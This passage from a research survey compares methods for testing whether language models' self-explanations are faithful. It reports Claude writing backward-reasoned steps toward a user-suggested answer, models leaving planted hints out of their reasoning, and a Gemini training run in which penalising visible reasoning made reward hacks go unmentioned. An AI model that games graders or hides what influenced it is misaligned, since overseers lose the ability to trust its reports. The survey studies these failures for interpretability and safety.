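Deleting words can leave text like "One of the, movies", which a language model has probably rarely seen. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the missing information or the broken sentence, so an explanation could score well by naming words that the sentence needs to be grammatical. An explanation could also score badly despite naming words the model used, if deleting those words doesn't remove their information. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could often guess the missing words and treat the gaps as typing errors.

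One reply is to tell the model about the gaps. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, replaced the named words with "REDACTED". Their prompt mentioned that the text might contain this marker and allowed "unknown" as an answer. On complete texts, the wording about redaction hardly affected the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. This result doesn't show that the model processes redacted texts normally.

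Madsen and colleagues also asked each model to redact the important words itself. For Llama 2 70B, the results were close to those obtained when a program redacted the listed words. They take this as evidence that the redaction markers cause no problems, since text the model wrote itself should be familiar to it. The agreement is reassuring, but a model can write very unusual text when asked.

Other replies change the test. Some researchers keep each word with a probability that depends on its score instead of deleting it, but an attribution method that gives every word a high score then keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Guide Labs proposes training a model on masked text, which does not help anyone who has to explain another company's model. A third option is to replace the words with realistic alternatives, as in the restaurant reviews with rude and friendly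 waiters, so the altered text is as natural as the original.

Madsen and colleagues counted a word list as faithful if the model could no longer answer after the listed words were redacted. This standard is strict, because a long review usually contains more clues than an explanation would mention, but their prompt had asked for words without which the answer would be impossible. The results depended heavily on the model and the task. Llama 2 70B gave faithful word lists for simple questions about where somebody was and for judging whether one text follows from another, but not for film reviews, where Mistral 7B did far better than every other model. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. These models are now old, and the study compared different kinds of self-explanation with each other, not with SHAP or LIME.

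*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduced MExGen, which allows a comparison of self-explanations and attributions on longer texts. MExGen adapts LIME and SHAP to models that write summaries or answer questions about a passage. It changes parts of the passage, runs the model on each version and gives the highest scores to the parts whose alteration changes the output most. It can score whole sentences as well as single words, which keeps the number of runs manageable for long passages. In the developers' tests on summaries and question answering, its scores were more faithful than the models' self-explanations.

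These tests favor attribution methods like MExGen, which finds important passages by altering the input, as the tests do. The result is not circular, because a method can still estimate the effects badly, and a user who wants to know what would happen if a passage changed needs this information. But self-explanations could score worse partly because they answer a different question. A model asked for its reasons may cite a general principle that appears nowhere in the passage, and deleting text cannot test that.

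### Comparing what an answer and its explanation draw on

CC-SHAP avoids editing the text by hand. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, designed it to check whether a model draws on the same input words when it answers and when it explains the answer. The calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate a Shapley value for each input word's contribution to the answer.
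2. Divide each value by the sum of all their absolute values, so that the result shows the word's share.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the shares.
4. Compare the two lists of shares with cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the question is "3 ! equals", and the shares for the answer are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shares for the explanation are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cosine similarity is:

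(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (√0.46 × √0.54) = 0.34 / 0.498 = 0.68

The model relied mainly on the number when it answered and mainly on the factorial sign when it explained.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 language models on five tasks, with 100 examples each. For explanations written after the answer, average scores on the three tasks in their main results ranged from −0.19 to 0.25, so the two lists of shares were not very similar. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the versions without chat training.

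Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and most earlier tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, so they do not present these figures as measurements of faithfulness. A model could use one internal pathway to answer and another to explain, and still produce matching outputs. They therefore consider agreement necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and argue that only examining the model's internals could determine whether an explanation is faithful.

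Agreement may not be necessary either. In the factorial example, a correct explanation has to say what the exclamation mark means, so it would draw on that symbol more than the answer did. A more serious problem is that CC-SHAP does not evaluate what an explanation asserts. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of her postcode and then writes, "Her postcode played no part in this decision." The model has to use the postcode in the prompt to write that sentence, so the false denial could score about as well as an honest admission.

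Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to increase this kind of agreement. SHAP takes too long for large datasets, so they used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. They collected about 428,000 explanations for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. For each question in the training data, a Llama model wrote five explanations. A program then ranked the five by how closely the words' order of importance for the explanation matched their order of importance for the answer. The researchers paired the best explanation with the worst and trained on these pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in a pair and less likely to write the rejected one.

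On a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, computed using LIME scores, rose from 0.182 to 0.206. The average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079, and accuracy fell slightly, from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training only on the best explanations, without rejected ones, lowered the average correlation to 0.107.

These gains are small and depend on the attribution method. Training with LIME improved agreement as measured by LIME but mostly not as measured by Integrated Gradients, and vice versa. The same explanation came out best under both methods about 20% of the time, which is what chance would produce with five to choose from, although Admoni and colleagues describe the methods' agreement on the best explanations as moderate. A second measure of agreement, also based on LIME scores, improved even though the training had not used it,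 and the researchers take this as evidence against gaming. But any error in LIME would affect both measures.

Three people rated 80 of the explanations for plausibility. The average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The training changed which words the explanations drew on but had no visible effect on how convincing they were, so readers could not have detected the change by judging plausibility.

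Zhao and Daumé trained models for a different kind of consistency, which they measured by how strongly an explanation supports or opposes the model's prediction. More than 62% of the explanations they analysed lacked this consistency, and preference training again improved it. An explanation can support a prediction well without giving the model's actual reason, as the story about the applicant's low income did when the model had used only her postcode.

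Attribution scores can also guide an explanation while the model is writing it. In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) first used altered inputs to show that models' explanations of their own decisions are often unfaithful. Their remedy, which requires no further training, uses an attribution method to produce a heatmap of the input words that mattered for the decision. It then adjusts the model's attention, which controls how much each input word influences the text being written, so that the explanation draws on those words. Alon and colleagues report significant improvements across several models, benchmarks and prompts.

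This combines the two forms of explanation, using the scores as evidence and the model to write the prose. Unlike giving a writer a table of SHAP values, it guides the model internally instead of through the prompt. The heatmap may still be wrong about the decision, and a model that attends to the right words can still write something false about them.

### Contradicting the explanation

Deleting words cannot test a reason that the input does not contain. For example, a model might say that the positive poles of two magnets cannot pull each other closer, because similar poles push each other away. The question mentions no such law, so there is nothing to delete. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, add the opposite of the explanation to the question and check whether the answer changes:

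faithfulness score = output for the question − output for the question plus the contradicted explanation

In the magnet example, the new question begins with the statement that similar poles pull each other closer. The model changes its answer from no to yes, so the explanation counts as faithful.

FaithLM also uses the score to improve explanations. One language model explains another's answer, and a program scores the explanation. The first model then uses its earlier attempts and their scores to try to write a better one. The process stops when contradicting the explanation reverses the answer, or after a fixed number of rounds. In an earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. Scores rose on all three datasets and levelled off within 20 rounds. The resulting explanations were also closer to those written by people.

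The test depends on whether the contradictions actually conflict with the explanations. To check this, the researchers ran pairs of the two through programs that classify whether statements conflict. In a sample of 100 cases, the programs classified up to 86% of pairs as conflicting for common-sense questions and up to 82% for questions about causes, so the remaining pairs may have tested something else.

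A more basic difficulty is that a relevant falsehood can change an answer whether or not the model had used the corresponding truth. A model could have memorised that the poles do not attract, without applying any law of magnetism. Telling it that similar poles attract would still imply the new answer, and a model that follows its prompt would give that answer. The score would then measure how strongly the prompt influences the model. A faithful explanation could also fail the test, because a model that did apply the law may reject the false statement and keep its answer.

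Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the score can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. But the improved scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the method searches for explanations whose contradictions change the answer, and the score measures how often they do. Grading the finished explanations with a measure that the search had not used would test the method better.

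### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

The most favourable evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which turns its prediction-based definition of faithfulness into a test. An observer, itself a language model, sees a question, the explained model's answer and a second question that differs slightly. It predicts the second answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The improvement is the basis for a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

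normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the observer less accurate.

Earlier tests often created the second question by inserting random words or having a language model rewrite the input, which could produce impossible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. This study instead used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features and put them into words. A pair might be two patients who differ only in age and chest pain. The 7,000 pairs came from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving a company, bank marketing and moral dilemmas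 about traffic accidents.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used five models as observers, some of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Near the top of that range, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

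Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the largest gain any observer could achieve. The estimates were 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for a minority of the errors.

A helpful explanation need not come from knowledge of the model's own workings. Any sensible account of heart disease might help an observer guess what a sensible model will say. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same first answer. These are the normalized gains for the three strongest models in each family:

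| Family | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the differences were statistically significant. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes this advantage to privileged self-knowledge. The Gemma models also had the advantage, even though they do not write hidden reasoning before answering, so access to such reasoning cannot be the only cause.

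The same table supports a more cautious reading, because explanations from other model families achieved about 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that an outsider could supply. The models probably learned similar ideas about heart disease and income from similar texts. The remaining advantage need not mean that a model inspects its own computation. A model that tends to give age a lot of weight may also tend to write about age, without any connection between the two on a particular answer.

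The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. The rates for the large commercial models were mostly between 6% and 8%. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

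The stated principle is fluent and respectable, and a reader persuaded by it would expect the car to go straight both times. The model's behaviour contradicts that expectation. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

In the income data, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not, so the models did not seem to be hiding their use of sensitive characteristics. The researchers conclude that most failures occur because models have difficulty describing how they used relevant facts. Their questions gave models little reason to conceal anything, so the result may not hold where an honest explanation would be embarrassing.

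### Attributions and self-explanations with the same observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did not give its observers attribution scores. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, made that comparison with three small language models that answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini had to predict the answer to the second question. It saw the passage, the first question and the first answer, either alone or with one of several explanations of that answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

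| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template naming the top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template naming the top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Template naming both | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

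Neither narrative explanations nor attributions were always more helpful. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but a plain template naming the sentence that MExGen scored as most important helped far more than a fluent self-explanation written after the answer. MExGen's attributions to single words were useless, probably because a word without its sentence gives little information about how the model processed the passage.

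The rewritten attributions are the most relevant to narratives. GPT-4o-mini turned the parts of the passage that MExGen had selected into one smooth sentence, with instructions to add nothing. This helped the observer much less than the sentence template did. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. Condensing the evidence into one sentence may also have removed details the observer needed, so a longer narrative might help more. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the rewritten attributions for Llama helped even less, adding 0.6 points.

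Much of reasoning's lead may come from what it reveals about the passage. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would give a date. The model's earlier reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. A careful reader could have learned the same fact from the passage.

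To separate the two kinds of information, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. That share is lower than in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but both studies indicate that an explanation can greatly improve predictions mainly because it describes the problem well, and that only a smaller part of the improvement is evidence about the model.

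Hong and Roth also trained small student models to copy the larger models' answers, with and without the larger models' explanations. Only reasoning written before the answer consistently helped the students. The gains from sentence templates did not carry over to this training, so the ranking of explanations depends on whether the learner reads them once or trains on them.

### Why the tests disagree

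Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight earlier tests on the same models and found very different results. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. One cause is that some tests require the answer to stay the same after an edit, such as rewording the model's reasoning, while others require it to change, for example after someone inserts a mistake into the reasoning. GPT-2, a much older model, ignored the edits, so it passed the first kind of test almost every time and almost never passed the second.

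The more important difference is between testing whether the named words affect the model's answer and testing whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on other inputs. For example, a model might explain, "The review is positive because it praises the acting." If the review also praises the music, deleting the remark about the acting may not change the answer, in which case the explanation fails the deletion test. An observer who reads it may still correctly predict that the model will classify other reviews that praise the acting as positive. An explanation that names the word "not" may pass the deletion test, because deleting that word may reverse the answer, but it barely helps the observer predict how the model will classify the next review.

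Some tests check whether an explanation mentions a particular change to the input. In a common version, researchers insert a word into the question and count the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. Another weakness of these tests is that a model could do well by repeating every word of the question, which would not tell anyone which word mattered.

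These differences may help explain why studies disagree about the effect of model size. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 models from eight families with altered questions and found that larger models gave more faithful explanations. Madsen and colleagues saw a similar trend with redacted words, except in the Falcon family. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend among models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that faithfulness rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among the Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear pattern among the commercial ones. The paper suggests that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. That would fit most of these results, but each study used a different test, so the trends are not directly comparable.

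To determine which test is best, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Comparing the tests with one another is not enough, because all of them could share the same error. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing what a language model has learned, then checks whether each test rates the faithful one higher.

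## Comparing explanations with a known or traced computation

Changing a model's input cannot settle a claim about the order of its steps, so checking such a claim requires independent knowledge of the computation. Researchers can train a model to follow a chosen decision rule. This determines which attributes matter and by how much, but not the steps the model takes to apply the rule. Researchers can also trace part of the model's internal computation as it answers, which gives some evidence about the steps themselves.

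### Planting a rule and asking for it

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one type of choice, so Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character always preferred the option with the higher weighted total. They trained the models on 50 choices per character and never gave them the weights.

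With invented figures and only two attributes, one of Macbeth's choices might look like this:

| | Floor area (weight +60) | Ceiling height (weight −80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condo A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 54 − 64 = −10 |
| Condo B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18 − 8 = +10 |

Macbeth takes condo B, which is smaller and has lower ceilings. A model that described his preferences based on common sense would be wrong about his preference for ceiling height.

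To find out which weights the models had actually learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices per character and fitted a simple statistical model to the results. These learned weights were close to the planted ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not work out the answer from their own choices, because no conversation contained both. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the learned ones:

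| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with the planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless, so general knowledge about condos cannot explain the later results. At a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the learned weights. Some of the apparent error may arise because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of the five weights. Plunkett and colleagues cite a best result of about 0.80 for people describing their own choices.

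For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters with no planted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Part of that gain may come from learning how to use the scale.

This is some of the best evidence that a self-explanation can contain information about the model that common sense does not supply. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, since the training that instilled a preference may also have taught the model to report it. The reports were also lists of numbers for a type of decision. They did not describe how the model reached any single choice, so they could not confirm that it "starts by looking at" the floor area.

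The planted rule also suits attribution methods because it is a weighted sum with no interactions, so averaging over orders loses nothing. These methods have more trouble with harder rules. In the 2021 paper *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues planted artificial marker words in training texts and made those words determine the correct label. After confirming that the models had learned the rule, they checked whether attribution methods scored the marker words highest. Some popular versions did poorly even when a single marker decided the label, while a simple gradient-based method worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model.

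In one of the rules, the order of two marker words decided the label. A sentence could state that swapping the words would reverse the label, but even a perfect score table could only put both words at the top.

### An addition with two paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, computes 36 + 59 when it answers immediately. Nobody had planted a method of addition in the model. The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

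When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The traced paths contain no carrying, and they run side by side rather than from right to left. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but learned to do arithmetic separately, from training that rewarded correct predictions.

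Claude's account misdescribes the process but still predicts the answers very well. An observer who believed it would expect Claude to answer 85 to 47 + 38, and would be right whenever Claude adds correctly. A test based on predicting answers would therefore score this self-explanation highly. The test could reveal the error only on sums that Claude gets wrong, because someone who forgets to carry is typically off by ten, while a model that combines the sum's approximate size with its last digit may make different mistakes.

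SHAP values cannot show how the model computed the sum either. With a baseline of 0 + 0, the values for 36 + 59 are 36 and 59 whether the model carries, uses two paths or looks up the answer in a memorised table. But they at least don't describe any steps, whereas Claude described a sequence of steps it did not follow.

One sum in one model doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong. Claude also gave this answer without writing anything down first. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers may use the written digits, and then the same explanation could be at least partly true.

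### Graphs that keep the order

The tool behind this result produces a third form of explanation, an attribution graph, which has scores like a SHAP table and an order like a narrative. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a "replacement model" to imitate part of the original model using internal features that people can often interpret, such as one that is active on mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph shows features as points and their contributions as arrows.

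Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features contribute to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A SHAP table for the same prompt could give high scores to "capital" and "Dallas", but it has no row for Texas, because Texas is not in the input. The graph can support a process claim such as "the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas". That claim is incomplete, though, because the graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the "Texas" features.

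Graphs can even support a claim that sounds invented, such as "Claude had a rhyme in mind before it began the line". Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. This evidence supports the claim reasonably well for this poem, though the researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

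### What a traced graph leaves out

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by intervening in Claude itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led Claude to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, without changing the original prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

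A narrator who had written that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step could have predicted that result. A test that changes the input could not have produced it, because the prompt stayed the same.

The interventions do not confirm everything in a graph. The researchers hold the early layers of the model fixed at their altered values during an intervention, so for some effects agreement with the graph is guaranteed and means nothing. They regard changes in the final answer as the most informative evidence. Their method has several other gaps:

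- The replacement model does not reproduce Claude exactly. "Error nodes" fill in the difference on each prompt, and nobody can interpret them.
- The method takes Claude's attention as given. A graph can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why Claude looked there.
- The researchers prune the graph, then group and label features by hand.
- They obtained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes.

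Even a good graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does, which weakens any claim that something played no part. The traced paths for 36 + 59 show no carrying. This is good evidence that the main route to the answer doesn't use it, but some carrying could in principle occur in the parts that the method misses.

### Putting a graph into words

A graph with hundreds of points is hard to read, so somebody has to describe it, and the description can go wrong just as a narrative about a SHAP table can. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this job for Llama 3.1 8B. Their program works directly with the model's own neurons:

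1. It keeps the neurons that contribute most to the answer.
2. For each neuron, it records which input words activate it and which possible answers it promotes or suppresses.
3. It groups neurons with similar records.
4. A language model describes what activates each group and what the group promotes, and another language model shortens this to a label such as "Dallas Texas".

To grade a description, the program gives it to a language model that cannot see the records and has to predict them. The grade is the correlation between the predictions and the actual figures. This is simulatability again, applied to a part of the model instead of the whole. For eight groups that people had put together by hand, the average grades were:

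| Subject of the description | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which input words activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which answers the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the language model, because the program produced 20 descriptions per group and kept the one with the highest grade. For the second row, Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the predictions from descriptions it had written, and it may predict best from its own phrasing.

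Interventions provide a check that doesn't depend on wording. When Arora and colleagues switched off the group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability Llama gave "Austin" on the Dallas question fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off the "capital city first token" group made Llama answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability, as though it had completed the first step and skipped the second.

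The groups can also help explain a mistake. On a question whose correct answer was Atlanta, Llama tended to answer with the state, Georgia. With several unimportant groups switched off, it still gave "Georgia" a probability of about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%. Switching off a group called "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, at 43.6% to 34.0%. This result would support the narrative "the model found the right state but was drawn to naming it".

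Other labels do badly under the same kind of check. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of replies to the unaltered prompt. Switching off the group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as expected from its label. But doubling the activity of a group labelled "safety refusal trigger" also raised it, to 66%, although a reader of that label would expect more refusals. A group labelled "urgent medication reminders" seemed to Arora and colleagues to be needed for following instructions in general.

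Some of the longer descriptions are plainly garbled, including one that connects "Rapids", as in Cedar Rapids, with New York City. Readers can at least see that something is wrong with these. The label "Safety refusal trigger" is more dangerous because it is short and clear but apparently misleading.

Arora and colleagues also traced 18 + 24 in Llama. As in Claude, many parts of the model contributed, including groups for sums near 42, for even sums and for particular digits. "42" remained the top answer whichever group they switched off or doubled, and its probability never fell below 70%. But when they switched off one of the groups for even numbers, the odd answers 41 and 43 appeared, at 2.8% and 1.5%, which fits the group's label.

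This is a problem for narratives, which usually name one or two causes. For example, "The model got 42 because it recognised an even sum" would exaggerate a small effect. When one group is removed, the remaining groups can also make up for the loss, just as a film review can still read as positive after one of its two words of praise is deleted. A group whose removal has no visible effect may therefore still have contributed.

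### Reasoning written before the answer

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can fail to explain the computation. They accept that this text cannot be a story invented after the answer, that its sentences appear in the order the model wrote them, and that its words become inputs to the answer. These features make written reasoning look like the best case for a narrative explanation.

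They ask the reader to imagine working on a problem at a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out the mental arithmetic that produced it. A language model is in a similar position. In their notation, if S is the text so far and M is the model, each step is:

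next S = S followed by M(S)

Only the text carries new information from one step to the next. Levy and colleagues therefore call it a state, meaning a record of what the process needs to continue, unlike a log, which records what the process has done.

Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. It begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, the program multiplies the first of the five earlier numbers by the last, the second by the second to last, and so on, then adds the products:

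1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs every number on the list, but the list doesn't show the products or the rule. A different program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second of each pair, leaving 1, 5 and 42. (The paper gives 1, 2 and 5, apparently by mistake.) A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still reach 42, but anyone who took those numbers literally would be misled.

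So written reasoning can be necessary for the answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. The argument shows that this is possible, but not how often real models leave out important steps or use words in a private sense. Levy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say flatly that the text is not a faithful explanation. The studies they cite found omissions and misleading passages in particular settings. Written reasoning was the most helpful explanation in Hong and Roth's prediction test, so it evidently carries some useful information.

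Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of a misleading derivation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the answer was 4. Each step follows from the one before, but the graph showed that Claude had used the suggested answer to choose 0.8. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes Claude as deciding on the final number and then finding steps that lead to it.

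The cosine is actually about 0.755, which gives 3. The written explanation had the order backwards and supported a wrong answer. A reader who checked only whether the steps were consistent would have found nothing wrong.

### Influences that the reasoning does not mention

Tracing a graph for every answer would take too much work, so researchers also plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are old by now, and the rates may differ for newer ones. The method detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, because a model that mentions the hint could still misdescribe everything else.

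Plunkett and colleagues point out that such studies measure which influences a model mentions without being asked, whereas their own experiment measures which ones it can report when asked. A model might be able to report an influence but still leave it out of its stated reasoning.

Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a good grade in training without doing the task as intended. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest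 hacking became 26% more common.

Counting suspicious words would have made the model appear to be improving. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. This estimate is rough because features that suggest hacking are not confirmed hacks.

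The penalty is a likely cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning. The evidence still comes from one small run that Google did not use for any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

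The same problem could affect other narrative explanations, because many of the methods in earlier sections reward a text based on a grader's score. If the grader gives lower scores to texts with certain admissions, a model can learn to leave them out without changing the behaviour they describe, and the remaining text may read just as well.

### Training on evidence from inside the model

A safer training target would be an account that researchers can compare with the computation. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training a model to report correctly how much weight it gives each attribute in a choice might make its reasoning more faithful without directly training the reasoning text. They did not test this, and they trained models only on choices between options with several attributes.

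In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained language models to put the results of existing interpretability methods into words. The models learned to describe what an internal feature represents, how a change to their internal activity would affect an answer, and which parts of the input influenced the output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, they could answer questions about cases they had not seen.

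Li and colleagues also had models explain one another. A model generally explained its own computation better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found a small advantage for self-explanations, but Li and colleagues used measurements taken inside the model as well as its answers. However, the explanations can be no more accurate than those measurements.

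An image classifier cannot describe itself, so another system has to write the text. Captioning software describes what is visible in a picture, which may not be what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a caption about the sail and hull would not explain its decision, even if it described the picture accurately. TEXTER, a 2026 method, tries to avoid this problem by finding the neurons that contributed most to the classification and matching the information in them with text. The choice of neurons depends on an attribution method, and the matching can introduce errors, so TEXTER's descriptions still need to be tested with the kind of intervention that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".

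## What readers prefer and what they understand

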